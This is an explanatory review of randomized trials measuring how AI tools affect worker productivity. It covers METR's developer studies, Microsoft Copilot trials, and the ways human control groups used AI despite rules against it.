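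Developers left few tasks incomplete after METR randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. They had promised to finish everything they submitted, but failed to finish seven AI-disallowed tasks and six AI-allowed ones. They deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the task turned out to be too hard, and told METR that the ban on AI was not the reason. Among developers with no unfinished tasks, the slowdown from allowing AI was 21%, close to the main result.

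The trial's weakness was that it included only 16 developers, all experts on large, mature projects. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a LessWrong post, models how results might vary if other researchers ran similar trials in other settings. If they varied as much as results do in medicine and economics, the probability that AI slows developers down on average would be only 71% to 79%, depending on the assumptions. One trial can't show how much trials differ, so these figures depend heavily on whether medicine and economics are good guides.

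After the trial, one developer told METR that they probably wouldn't take part again, because they didn't want to risk losing AI on half their work. Nobody had raised this concern during recruitment, but developers who felt strongly about it may never have applied.

### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR no longer trusted the results by the following February. The trial had 57 developers, 10 from the first trial and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. METR paid $50 an hour, less than in the first trial.

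| Group | Developers | Hourly pay | Change in task time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The first two rows don't reliably show how much AI tools improved during 2025, because the second covers only the ten people who came back, working for a third of the earlier pay on tasks they chose to submit. Both follow-up intervals also include zero. METR does think that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but mainly because of what participants said in conversation. It calls the trial's data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

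### Developers who declined and tasks they held back

More developers than before told METR that they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even though METR was offering to pay them for tasks they chose themselves. One developer from the first trial wanted to help with the research but also really liked AI. If the developers who decline are right about how much AI helps them, the trial loses the people it helps most. METR thinks it was probably missing the most active adopters of AI, who may be the most interesting group. They would matter especially in a frontier lab, where heavy use of agents is normal.

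Developers who did join could still protect their favorite uses of AI by choosing which tasks to submit. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Because of the coin flip, such a task would take an average of 11 hours if submitted, compared with two if the developer kept it out of the trial and used AI. Submitting a task on which AI makes no difference adds no time. The coin flip therefore discourages developers from submitting the tasks on which AI would save the most time.

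Another developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The share of tasks held back could be much lower. For example, if 40% of developers each held back a quarter of their tasks, and everyone had the same number of tasks, 10% of all tasks would be missing.

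### Why the standard estimates can't recover the missing tasks

A task that a developer never submits isn't in either group, so it can't affect the intent-to-treat estimate. The complier estimate adjusts for take-up, but the take-up figures also come only from submitted tasks. Even if every developer followed every random assignment, both estimates would describe only the work that developers were willing to risk doing without AI.

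The invented lab could at least count its always-takers and observe their output with AI. METR doesn't know how many tasks developers withheld, or how long those tasks would have taken with or without AI.

The average over all the developers' work is:

*average time saved = share submitted × saving on submitted tasks + share withheld × saving on withheld tasks*

Suppose that developers hold back a fifth of their tasks from the trial, that AI would halve the time those tasks take, and that it saves 4% on the rest. The average saving across all tasks is then 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 13%, but the trial would measure 4%. Correcting for noncompliance at the rate in the first trial would raise that only to about 5%. Running the trial on ten times as many tasks would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 13%.

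The answer changes a lot with the two unknowns:

| Share of tasks withheld | AI saves 25% on them | AI saves 50% | AI saves 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| 20% | 8% | 13% | 21% |
| 40% | 12% | 22% | 38% |

The last column matches the developer who expected a task to take two hours rather than 20. These averages also weight short and long tasks equally. If, without AI, tasks in the withheld fifth would take three times as long as other tasks, halving their time would save about 24% of all the developers' working hours rather than 13%.

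Researchers can put loose bounds on the average time saving if they know what share of tasks developers kept out of the trial. AI can't save more than 100% of a task's time, so if a fifth of tasks are missing and AI doesn't slow those down, the average saving across all tasks is between about 3% and 23%. To calculate even this range, researchers would need a list of everything the developers worked on, including the tasks kept out of the trial.

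A lab could prevent refusals, at least on paper, by ordering its researchers to take part, but researchers have a lot of freedom over what they do each day. If a lab took AI away from one group for two months, a researcher who needed to rewrite a large data pipeline might put it off until she got her tools back and work on theory instead. If the theory is almost as valuable, the measured loss in output value will be small. If she gets little done during the trial but catches up quickly afterwards, delayed work will be counted as lost and the benefit of AI will be overstated. The lab would have to keep recording output after the trial ended to distinguish delayed work from lost work.

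### Unfinished tasks and parallel agents

Other problems in METR's follow-up arose after randomization. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if they couldn't use AI on it, and one completed none of their AI-disallowed tasks. In principle, an intent-to-treat analysis includes every assigned task, but an unfinished task has no completion time.

A hypothetical example with ten tasks in each group shows how this could distort the result. Without AI, eight tasks take two hours and two take ten hours, for an average of 3.6 hours. AI halves all of these times, so the AI-allowed average is 1.8 hours. If developers give up on the two long AI-disallowed tasks, the remaining eight average 2 hours, and AI appears to save 10% rather than 50%. An adjustment for forecast difficulty, like the one in the first trial, would fix this if developers knew in advance which tasks were long, but not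 if those tasks turned out to be unexpectedly hard. It also wouldn't help with the developer who finished nothing without AI, because there are no AI-disallowed times to compare.

As agents such as Claude Code and Codex spread during 2025, developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they would do something unrelated while the agent worked. For example, a developer might spend 10 minutes writing instructions, leave the agent running for an hour, and then spend 20 minutes checking the result. If the task would have taken 90 minutes by hand, AI has saved either nothing or two thirds of the time, depending on whether the hour counts. The saving is closer to two thirds if the developer did useful work during that hour, and closer to nothing if they spent it watching the agent.

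Some developers told METR that AI had also led them to attempt different kinds of tasks, ones that agents are good at, and some said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they had AI. These changes make time per task a poor measure of productivity. In a May 2026 note, METR distinguishes uplift on the tasks people used to do, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in the value of their work, and shows that these can differ substantially.

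METR judged all of these problems less severe than refusals and withheld tasks. That seems right for the unfinished tasks if they were rare. But timing problems will get worse as developers run more agents at once, and hours per task may be a nearly meaningless measure in a lab where one researcher supervises many agents.

### A lower bound, or an effect of lower pay?

METR thinks its follow-up estimates are likely a lower bound on AI's true effect on these developers' productivity, because the developers expected AI to help a lot with the missing tasks. It also thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error.

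Developers in the first trial were too optimistic about AI in general, but they had some idea of which tasks suited it, and that is enough for withholding tasks to bias the results. They had forecast that AI would cut their times by 24%, and it increased them instead. But Becker and colleagues found that developers weren't slowed down on tasks where they had forecast the biggest savings, and that the slowdown was worse where they had forecast smaller ones. If the forecasts had contained no information, the withheld tasks might have been no different from the others, and leaving them out would have done no harm.

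The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour could instead explain the refusals, since experienced programmers may have valued their time at more than $50. If so, the trial didn't necessarily lose the people whom AI helps most. It could even have lost those whom AI helps least, because the first trial gave some evidence that AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew best. Losing them would raise the estimate of how much AI helps.

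For withheld tasks, however, lower pay probably made the same bias worse. Submitting the task that needs two hours with AI and 20 without means an average of nine extra hours of work. The developer would earn an average of $1,650 for it at the old rate but only $550 at the new one. A task that takes two hours either way also pays less, but submitting it adds no work. The pay cut would therefore have made developers especially reluctant to submit the tasks on which AI saves the most time.

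METR accepts that the lower pay rate probably contributed, but after its interviews and surveys it thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause. The surveys support this for the tasks that developers held back, because the developers gave the lack of AI as their reason. They are weaker evidence about people who never joined. METR changed the pay, the mix of projects and the AI tools at the same time, so it can't separate their effects on recruitment. It could have measured the effect of pay by randomly offering some developers $50 and others $150, and comparing how many accepted.

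METR is probably right that withheld tasks pulled its estimates down, but "lower bound" shouldn't be read as a guaranteed minimum. With an interval from −15% to +9%, AI could have slowed the new developers down even on the tasks they submitted. Time savings would also overstate the gain if the AI-allowed work was worse. Becker and colleagues point out that developers may get worse at working without AI as they use it more, so part of a measured speed-up could come from slower work on AI-disallowed tasks. A lab that has relied on agents for a year would face the same problem. Its holdout group would measure how much the lab would lose by taking the tools away now, which may be more than it gained by adopting them.

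### What the data show about differences between tasks and developers

METR's selection argument depends on AI's time savings varying between tasks or developers, because otherwise it wouldn't matter much which ones were missing. METR published the follow-up data, so outsiders could look for that variation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a forum post by TFD, estimated an overall speed-up of 6%. The speed-up was 12% on tasks that developers had expected to take at least an hour longer without AI, and 5% on the others. The highest estimate for an individual developer was 25%.

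These differences are consistent with METR's argument but are weak evidence for it. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after trying others, partly to get a larger contrast, and didn't calculate the uncertainty in the results. With an average of about 14 tasks per developer, even the 25% figure could be partly due to luck, although TFD's method reduces this effect by pulling extreme estimates toward the average.

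TFD also made a rough allowance for the missing data by assuming that half of all tasks and developers are missing, and that the missing half resembles the tasks and developers in the sample that AI helped most. Combining this half with the observed data gives a speed-up of about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favor a large effect and doesn't present 20% as a best guess. Half is probably too high, given METR's view that selection affected only a minority of tasks and developers. But the missing work could also be unlike anything in the sample. If developers withhold every task on which AI would save 90% of the time, the sample contains no such tasks to extrapolate from.

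To avoid refusals, METR has since tried letting everyone use AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned each person one of two models. The pilot therefore measured the benefit of a newer model over an older one, not the benefit of having AI at all.

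## Copilot trials at Microsoft and other companies

Between 2022 and 2024, Microsoft and dozens of other companies ran trials that gave a new AI tool to randomly chosen staff while everyone else carried on as before. The main problems were that many people who got the tool didn't use it, and that some companies gave it to the control group before the trial had produced much data. Refusals were less of a problem because, unlike METR's developers, the control group didn't have to give up tools they already liked, and people rarely object to going without something they have never used.

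The trials tested two Microsoft products. GitHub Copilot, at the time, suggested the next lines of code while a developer typed. Microsoft 365 Copilot summarizes and drafts text inside Outlook, Teams, Word and other office programs. Neither tool could do a day's work by itself, which today's agents can, so the size of their effects is mostly of historical interest. Microsoft employees helped write both analyses.

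### GitHub Copilot at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzed trials that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer ran to decide how widely to adopt GitHub Copilot.

Microsoft started its trial in September 2022. It randomized 616 developers individually and another 1,130 by team, then emailed the treated group an invitation to sign up. It sent the controls nothing, so at first they had little reason to feel left out. Accenture, a consulting firm, started in July 2023 at offices in Southeast Asia. It sent an email, offered a training session and asked managers to encourage their staff to use Copilot. The manufacturer used a phased release. It invited 432 teams in six weekly waves, according to Peng's registry entry for the trials, *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (2024).

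| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers analyzed | 1,521 | 316 | 3,030 |
| Treated / control | 755 / 766 | 193 / 123 | Everyone invited, in random order |
| Treated take-up before controls had access | 8.5% after two weeks, 44% by week 29 | 62% by week 21 | No fixed groups |
| Developers who used Copilot before they were allowed to | 10 | 1 | 24, excluded from the analysis |
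| When controls got access | April 2023 | December 2023 | Within about six weeks |
| Later take-up, treated / control | 76% / 64% (January 2024) | 69% / 24% (April 2024) | No fixed groups |

Take-up here means having tried Copilot at least once, even if the developer then stopped. There was very little contamination, at least with Copilot itself. Excluding the manufacturer's 24 early users was a mistake, because it removed rule-breakers only from the group still waiting for an invitation. But they were less than 1% of the sample, so this probably made little difference.

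### Using the lottery to estimate the effect on users

The main outcome was the number of pull requests a developer completed each week. A pull request is a batch of code changes that a developer submits for review, so it roughly corresponds to one finished task. Cui and colleagues modeled it like this:

*weekly pull requests = b × (1 once the developer has tried Copilot, 0 before) + the developer's usual output + the week's usual output + chance*

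The two "usual output" terms remove lasting differences between developers and dips that affect everyone, such as holidays. But if developers tend to try Copilot just as they start a busy project, an ordinary regression would count the extra work as an effect of Copilot. Cui and colleagues therefore used random assignment as an instrument, estimating *b* only from the differences in use that the lottery created. In a simple trial, this is equivalent to dividing the difference in output by the difference in take-up, as in the invented lab.

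They also gave more weight to weeks when the gap in take-up was large. When only 8.5% of Microsoft's treated group had signed up, the two groups were working nearly the same way, so a week's data contained little information about Copilot's effect.

Combining the three companies, Cui and colleagues estimated that Copilot increased completed pull requests by 26.08% among users, with a standard error of 10.3 (a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%). The weighting affects this result a lot. Without it, the estimate in their appendix is 18.7%, with a standard error of 15.1, which is compatible with no effect. At Microsoft, the weighting raised the estimate from 10.5% to 27.4% and roughly halved the standard error. The two Microsoft estimates may differ only by chance, but the weighted one mostly reflects the last weeks before controls got access, when Copilot may have been better than at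 the start of the trial.

The combined figure is an average that gives more weight to more precise estimates. The published standard errors imply weights of about 64% for Microsoft, 30% for Accenture and 6% for the manufacturer. The manufacturer supplied more than three fifths of the developers, but it released the tool to about 3,000 people in phases over six weeks, so its teams differed in access for only a few weeks. Its estimate was a 54% increase with a standard error of 43. Accenture's five-month holdout of 123 people contributed to a more precise estimate.

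### The ITT estimates, and why they stop early

Cui and colleagues calculated ITT estimates separately, using only the first 29 weeks at Microsoft and the first 21 at Accenture, because controls were about to start using Copilot in large numbers. After that, the ITT estimate would compare being offered Copilot early with being offered it late, rather than with not having it, and the difference would shrink even if Copilot worked just as well.

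| | ITT estimate (standard error) | Complier estimate (standard error) | Take-up gap implied by the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 3.9% (3.8) | 22.2% (22.0) | 18 points |
| Accenture | 9.4% (9.7) | 18.7% (19.0) | 50 points |
| Combined | 4.7% (3.6) | 20.2% (14.4) | |

The last column is the ITT estimate divided by the complier estimate. Microsoft's figure is only 18 points, although 44% of the treated group had tried Copilot by week 29, because most of them started in the final weeks and the average gap in use between the groups over the whole period was much smaller. Dividing 3.9% by the final take-up of 44% would give an effect of about 9% rather than 22%.

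Dividing the combined ITT estimate by the combined complier estimate doesn't give a take-up gap in the same way, because the two estimates weight the companies differently. Microsoft's low take-up made its complier estimate noisy, so it has only 43% of the weight in the combined complier estimate, compared with about 86% in the combined ITT estimate.

None of these estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, they suggest that offering Copilot raised output by about 5% on average and using it raised output by about 20%. Cui and colleagues argue that managers may do better to plan around the effect on users, since adoption was rising quickly. This approach makes sense only if later adopters gain as much as the people who responded to the first emails, which the trials can't show.

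Cui and colleagues also compared how adopters' output changed with how other developers' output changed, without relying on the lottery. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, this comparison gives the average effect on everyone who adopted. That effect was 7.6% at Microsoft, compared with 27.4% for compliers, and 52.7% at Accenture, compared with 17.9% for compliers. Compliers may therefore have gained more than other adopters at Microsoft but less at Accenture.

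### Why Microsoft ended its holdout early

Microsoft gave the control group access to Copilot sooner than planned, in April 2023, or on May 3 according to an earlier draft by Cui and colleagues. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI coding tools were becoming well known, and developers in the control group had started asking for Copilot. Some of the teams asking for it were building AI-related products, according to Cui and colleagues. Microsoft accepted that as a reason for an exception, but the same reason would apply to almost everyone at a frontier lab.

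The people running the trials also had to persuade managers to wait. How long managers would wait depended partly on how important Copilot seemed, and at the manufacturer they would accept only a phased release. If managers lose patience sooner when a tool looks valuable, trials will be shortest for the better tools, which companies most need to measure.

Because of the early release, Microsoft lost data when it would have been most useful. Take-up had stayed low through the autumn and winter, until the company sent the treated group two reminder emails in February 2023. Within two weeks, take-up reached 42.5%. The groups had not differed much until then, and the controls got Copilot soon afterwards.

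Still, the slow start may have hurt the trial more than the early end did. If the gap in take-up had been 42 points throughout the first 29 weeks, the standard error of the complier estimate would have been about 9 rather than 22, with the same noise in output. Microsoft could have achieved much of that improvement by sending the reminders in September.

After the release, Cui and colleagues could still use the treated group's lead in adoption, but by January 2024 it had shrunk to about 12 percentage points. If Copilot raises users' output by 26%, a 42-point lead produces a difference in output of about 11% between the groups, while a 12-point lead produces only 3%. With the smaller lead, the company would need about 13 times as many developers to estimate the effect on users equally precisely from a week of data.

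Another problem with the later data is that treated users had more practice, but the regression makes no distinction among people who have tried Copilot. If people get better at using it, some of the difference between the groups comes from experience, and the calculation wrongly attributes that part to the 12% who used Copilot only because of their assignment. A longer holdout could also have tested whether practice helps. The estimated gain was about 32% both in a developer's first three months and after that, but the standard errors were 18 and 22 percentage points, so the true gain could have risen or fallen substantially.

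Accenture's five-month trial lasted as long as planned, but it was the company's second attempt. It had abandoned the first after laying off 19,000 employees in April 2023, including 42% of the developers in the trial. The layoffs affected both groups about equally, so the remaining 204 developers still made a fair comparison. But until October, nobody recorded whether controls used Copilot. Assuming that none of them did, Cui and colleagues estimated that Copilot reduced pull requests by 39%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including the abandoned trial would lower their main result from 26% to 21%.

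Leaving out this trial is defensible because records of tool use are missing. But it was also the only one of the four trials with a negative estimate for pull requests, and nobody had registered an analysis plan in advance. An intention-to-treat (ITT) estimate, at least, doesn't need those records. The companies should still have kept collecting them, since logging who opens a tool takes little effort.

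### Microsoft 365 Copilot at 66 firms

Microsoft at first sold each company at most 300 licenses for Microsoft 365 Copilot, far fewer than the number of staff who could have used one, so some office workers would have gone without the tool even if there had been no trial. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes how 66 large firms each gave at least 50 licenses to randomly chosen workers between September 2023 and October 2024. Microsoft tracked 7,137 workers, half of whom received licenses, for up to 24 weeks.

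Firms lost almost nothing through this holdout, because licenses were scarce and one that went to one worker would otherwise have gone to another. Even so, two more firms signed up but never randomized, and five left before the 24 weeks were over. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on 56 of the firms, adds that most kept their highest-priority workers out of the trial, because anyone in it had only a 50% chance of getting a license. Developers in METR's follow-up similarly held back the tasks they most wanted AI for. A lab's managers would presumably want to exempt the team training the next flagship model, because that team's uplift may matter most.

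About 90% of treated workers used Copilot at least once, but the median worker used it in only 39% of weeks, and 1.6% used it every week. Weekly use peaked at 55% when workers first got access and settled at around 37% in the last two months. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another.

Controls could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool that their employer allowed, and some got a Copilot license despite their assignment. The trial therefore measured what Copilot added to whatever AI people already had. Microsoft didn't track use of outside tools, which could have affected the results. In another Microsoft trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), a quarter of controls said they had used another AI tool for the task, mostly ChatGPT.

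### Effects on email, meetings and documents

Dillon and colleagues reported an intention-to-treat estimate for each outcome and a complier estimate for regular users, defined as people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

| Outcome | Average before the trial | ITT estimate | Effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on email per week | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Hours in Teams meetings per week | 5.2 | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
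| Hours from starting a Word document to finishing it | 187 | −5 (not significant) | −10 (not significant) |
| The same, for documents with several authors | 288 | −42 | −73 |
| Documents finished per week | 0.76 | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |

The clearest result is for email, but the estimated effect on users depends on who counts as a user. If everyone who used the tool at least once counts, the saving is about 1.4 hours a week (the intention-to-treat estimate of 1.3 hours divided by 0.9). If only regular users count, it is 3.6 hours, or 31% of all email time. The larger figure is probably too high, because it attributes occasional users' savings to regular users.

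The way Microsoft measured time made an even bigger difference. In the earlier report, workers spent about 2.8 hours a week reading email, and a license saved them 12 minutes. The later paper counts whole sessions in Outlook, including gaps of up to 15 minutes between emails, and finds a saving of about 77 minutes. Neither measure includes the time a worker spends reading Copilot's answer when she asks its separate chat window to summarize her inbox, so some of the apparent saving may be reading that moved to the chat window.

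Copilot had no clear effect on time in meetings, although workers used it more in Teams than in any other program. Dillon and colleagues suggest that a worker can change how she handles email on her own but can't shorten a meeting without her colleagues' agreement. The median worker had just one close colleague with a license. They tested this explanation by comparing workers with many licensed colleagues to workers with few, and found no significant differences. But even in the group with more, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average, so the test was weak. If they are right, a lab that randomizes individuals within teams will miss any gains that depend on a whole team changing how it works.

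The trial also provides little evidence about productivity. Microsoft couldn't see the content of anyone's work, and workers didn't finish noticeably more documents. The data don't show what workers did with the hours they saved, or whether it was more valuable than email.

### Why people with a tool don't use it

Across the three GitHub Copilot trials, 30% to 40% of developers never tried the tool, although it was free to them and worked inside the software they already used. Cui and colleagues had only anecdotes about why, but the two sets of trials contain some clues.

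One reason some developers didn't use Copilot was inattention. Microsoft's reminders increased sign-ups so quickly that many developers must have missed or forgotten the first email. Their months of non-use don't show whether Copilot would have helped them.

Training and encouragement probably matter too. At Accenture, more than 60% of the treated group, which had both, tried Copilot within about two months. The controls got access in December 2023, and only 24% had tried it by April 2024. Because the lottery had made the groups similar, the difference probably comes from how the company introduced the tool. In the office trial, a worker's firm explained 26% of the variation in use, compared with 12% for previous habits with email, meetings and documents, and 4% for industry. Dillon and colleagues suspect that firms differed in training and management, but they had no data on either.

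Sometimes the tool doesn't suit the job. More than half of the workers in the office trial didn't use Word regularly, so they had little need for an assistant that drafts Word documents. People who spent more time in meetings before the trial used Copilot more, which makes sense if its best feature was summarizing meetings.

Finally, some people try a tool and go back to their old habits. The fall in weekly use from 55% to 37% is better evidence about Copilot's value than the number of people who never opened it, because those who stopped had tried it. But training sessions accounted for part of the early peak, and people can misjudge whether a tool saves them time, as METR's developers did. GitHub Copilot's figures don't show how many developers stopped, because they count anyone who tried it once as a user from then on. If many soon did, the 26% gain is an average that includes them, and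 steady users may have gained more.

What a company should do with an ITT estimate also depends on why some workers didn't use the tool. If they didn't know how, training might bring the average gain closer to the effect on users. If the tool doesn't help with their kind of work, the company may never gain more than the ITT estimate. Dillon and colleagues expected the long-run effect of Microsoft 365 Copilot to lie between the ITT estimate and the effect on users, because more workers would learn to use it but might gain less than the early enthusiasts. That seems a safer guess than assuming everyone would gain as much as the early users.

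A frontier lab that withheld all AI from its control group would have few never-takers (people who don't use a tool even when given access), because nearly everyone there already relies on AI. But a lab that randomized access to a new internal agent could easily repeat Microsoft's experience, with half of the treated group staying on the old version for months.

### A negotiation game in which people declined good advice

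In the office trials, nobody knew how much the non-users would have gained. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied non-use in a game where they could measure how well the AI played. Three people trade colored chips that are worth different amounts to each player. In simulations, three AI players achieved 59.5% of the greatest possible gain from trade, compared with 53.7% for groups of humans.

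The 243 participants played three games, with a different kind of help in each. An "advisor" suggested moves, a "coach" commented on the player's own plan, and a "delegate" took the turn itself. Players could refuse the help at any time. Between 28% and 38% of them, depending on the kind of help, never used it to propose a trade.

Trust and control were common reasons for refusing the AI's help. One player wrote, "I don't trust AI bots", and people who trusted AI more before the game used it more. When asked which kind of help they would choose in future, 44% picked the advisor and only 19% the delegate. Yet only the delegate seemed to raise a group's total gains, and that result was no longer significant after a correction for testing several kinds of help. The game's design also discouraged use, because the AI took about 10 seconds of a 60-second turn to answer and players weren't told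 in the instructions how good it was. The refusals are therefore better evidence of what players believed and how much they liked being in charge than of the AI's quality.

Access to the delegate raised a player's score by 0.028, from 0.179 in games without AI. Zhu and colleagues then adjusted for non-use with Bloom's correction, which assumes that access did nothing for non-users. They divided 0.028 by the share of players who used the delegate for at least one proposal (64.6%), which gives an effect of 0.043 among users.

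But players who never used the AI delegate to make an offer scored higher on average (0.218) than those who did (0.201). These non-users made up 35.4% of players and scored 0.039 above the no-AI average, so they account for about 0.014 (0.354 × 0.039) of the 0.028 gain, or half of the apparent benefit of access.

Zhu and colleagues give two possible explanations: the delegate may have offered better trades to everyone at the table, or stronger players may have preferred to play for themselves. They think the second explains at least part of the result, because the advisor's users also made good offers, yet non-users in those games did no better than usual. The no-AI scores also came from an earlier study rather than a randomized control group, so some of the difference could come from which players each study recruited. To the extent that the first explanation is right, 0.043 overstates what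 users gained from their own use of the delegate.

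## Trials in which the control group used AI anyway

When Microsoft withheld GitHub Copilot from some of its developers in 2022, those developers had few good substitutes, but by 2025 anyone with a phone had several. Researchers have since told control groups to work without AI and found that up to a third of the participants used it anyway. The true rates may be higher, because people who break a rule tend to hide it.

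### Detecting AI use from pasted text

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve online. They read an email from an imaginary boss and a short report, then wrote a reply explaining what had gone wrong and what to do about it. The treatment group had an AI assistant on the page. The task took about 10 minutes on average, and the best performers earned gift cards worth about $18, or more than 15 hours' pay at the local minimum wage.

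Cruces and colleagues told everyone not to consult outside sources or leave the page, and a pop-up reminded those who left. Even so, 31% of controls left during the task. Leaving isn't proof of AI use, since 19% of treated participants left too, although they had an assistant in front of them. The researchers therefore looked for further evidence about the controls who had left:

- They searched each answer, along with snapshots of it from every minute of the task, for emojis, bullet points and scraps of conversation with a chatbot. This identified 6% of all controls as AI users.
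- They measured the largest jump in word count between one snapshot and the next. Among treated participants, the median was 198 words for those who used the assistant and 28 for those who didn't. Controls who had left the page counted as AI users if their answer grew by more than 75 words between snapshots. This added another 7%.

The total was 13% of controls, compared with 84% of treated participants who used the assistant.

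The snapshots make AI use harder to disguise, because they show a sudden jump in the text when someone pastes in a chatbot's answer, even if she rewords it afterward. But a participant who consults a chatbot on her phone and types out the answer never leaves the page, so this method would count her as compliant. It would also miss someone who asked a chatbot what had gone wrong and then wrote the reply herself.

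The 75-word threshold also misses some people who paste AI text. Cruces and colleagues set it at the 25th percentile for treated AI users, so a quarter of known users fall below it. The word-count test flagged 12% of controls. If controls paste in the same way as treated users, the true figure is about 12 / 0.75 = 16%, and it's higher if they paste more cautiously to hide their AI use. The test could also flag people who didn't use AI, such as a participant who drafts her reply in a word processor and pastes it in.

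### What 13% contamination did to the estimates

The intention-to-treat (ITT) estimate compares participants by the group they were assigned to, so errors in detecting AI use don't affect it. AI use in the control group lowers the estimate because it raises that group's scores. The table shows scores in standard deviations (SD). The bottom row assumes that controls who used AI gained as much from it as compliers did.

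| | Lower education | Higher education |
|---|---|---|
| Treated participants who used AI | 81% | 86% |
| Controls judged to have used AI | 11% | 15% |
| ITT estimate | 1.24 SD | 0.83 SD |
| Complier estimate | 1.77 SD | 1.17 SD |
| ITT estimate if no controls had used AI | 1.44 SD | 1.01 SD |

Contamination therefore reduced the ITT estimates by about 14% and 17%, which is why Cruces and colleagues call their estimates conservative. If the method detected only half of the controls who used AI, the complier estimates should instead be about 2.1 and 1.5 SD, and the estimates without contamination should be about 1.7 and 1.3 SD.

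The trial's main finding is that AI closed about three quarters of the performance gap between the two education groups. Contamination hardly affects this finding, because it seems to have raised both control groups' scores by similar amounts, a little under 0.2 SD. A lab comparing uplift between two teams could also tolerate some contamination if it is similar in both. Contamination is a bigger problem for a lab that wants to know the size of the uplift, because raising the control group's scores makes the measured uplift smaller.

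### Warnings and screen recordings

Programmers broke the rule against using AI more often. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn an unfamiliar programming library less well when AI helps them code. They ran the study through a fellowship program at Anthropic but recruited participants from online platforms for paid tasks. In their first pilot, with 39 people, 35% of the no-AI group used AI. The platform's records showed these participants copying the instructions and pasting code back in, and some admitted using AI.

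In their second pilot, with 107 people, Shen and Tamkin gave stricter warnings, but about 25% of the no-AI group still used AI. It isn't clear that the warnings helped. If half of each pilot's participants were controls, the two pilots' rates come from only about 20 and 53 people, and chance could easily produce the difference of 10 percentage points between them. Participants also used AI on the quiz meant to measure what they had learned, so noncompliance can distort the outcome measure as well as the comparison between groups.

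Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform where they could record participants' screens. In two more pilots of 20 people each, they saw no forbidden AI use. Recording probably deterred some cheating, but the new platform also had different workers, which may explain part of the improvement. The two pilots had only about 20 controls in total, and if 10% of such people cheat, a group of that size would include no cheaters about one time in eight. Screen recordings would also miss AI use on a phone. METR's developers recorded their screens too, and still used AI in about 6% of the recordings of tasks where it was forbidden.

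### Why people who run these trials expect cheating

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running trials of AI's effect on human performance, only one of whom worked at an AI company. One interviewee expected much more cheating than in drug trials, particularly if controls have internet access. Control participants with a browser can open a chatbot in seconds, whereas patients in a drug trial's control group probably can't get the drug.

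Researchers often pay for performance so that participants try as hard as they would in real life, but the same payment rewards controls for cheating. In Argentina, a control could hope to earn two days' wages by pasting a paragraph into ChatGPT. Paskov and colleagues point out that contamination may be less of a problem if participants have little reason to do well, but the results of such a trial also apply less well to people who care about their work. A frontier lab couldn't weaken its researchers' incentives, because they would still want promotions, credit for discoveries and a better model than the competition's while in the control group.

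The interviewees suggested monitoring the control group's AI use and removing people who break the rules. They also suggested an amnesty after the trial, when participants could admit to using AI without penalty. Other suggestions were to hand out restricted laptops, block AI sites on the network, and keep the two groups apart by scheduling them at different times or recruiting them from different places. Several thought it important to reward compliance instead of relying only on surveillance.

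Removing participants who are caught using AI, or who confess to it, undoes the random assignment. A lab would do better to keep everyone in the data and use the confessions to estimate how many control participants used AI. An amnesty would suit this purpose because it can uncover use that left no record. A lab could also pay participants a bonus for keeping an honest diary of their AI use, whether or not it shows violations.

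Paskov and colleagues distinguish contamination from spillovers, in which the control group benefits from AI indirectly, through conversations, shared strategies or joint work. Both get worse as trials become longer and more realistic.

### Eight weeks without AI

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a long trial with little apparent contamination. Over eight weeks, 153 novices worked on laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions. The 76 controls could use the internet but not AI.

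During sessions, controls used laptops and phones supplied by the researchers. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked chatbots and the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. Controls could read online forums but not post on them, and they had no email or messaging. They also worked in a different space from the treated group. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 (about 5%) said they had used AI to help them study, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Leaving these four out didn't change any conclusions.

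The firewalls worked only during sessions. Hong and colleagues told participants not to study the topics at home and told controls not to use AI for help, but they could not control how anyone used their own laptop in the evening. The 5% figure relies on people admitting they broke a rule, so it is better read as a minimum.

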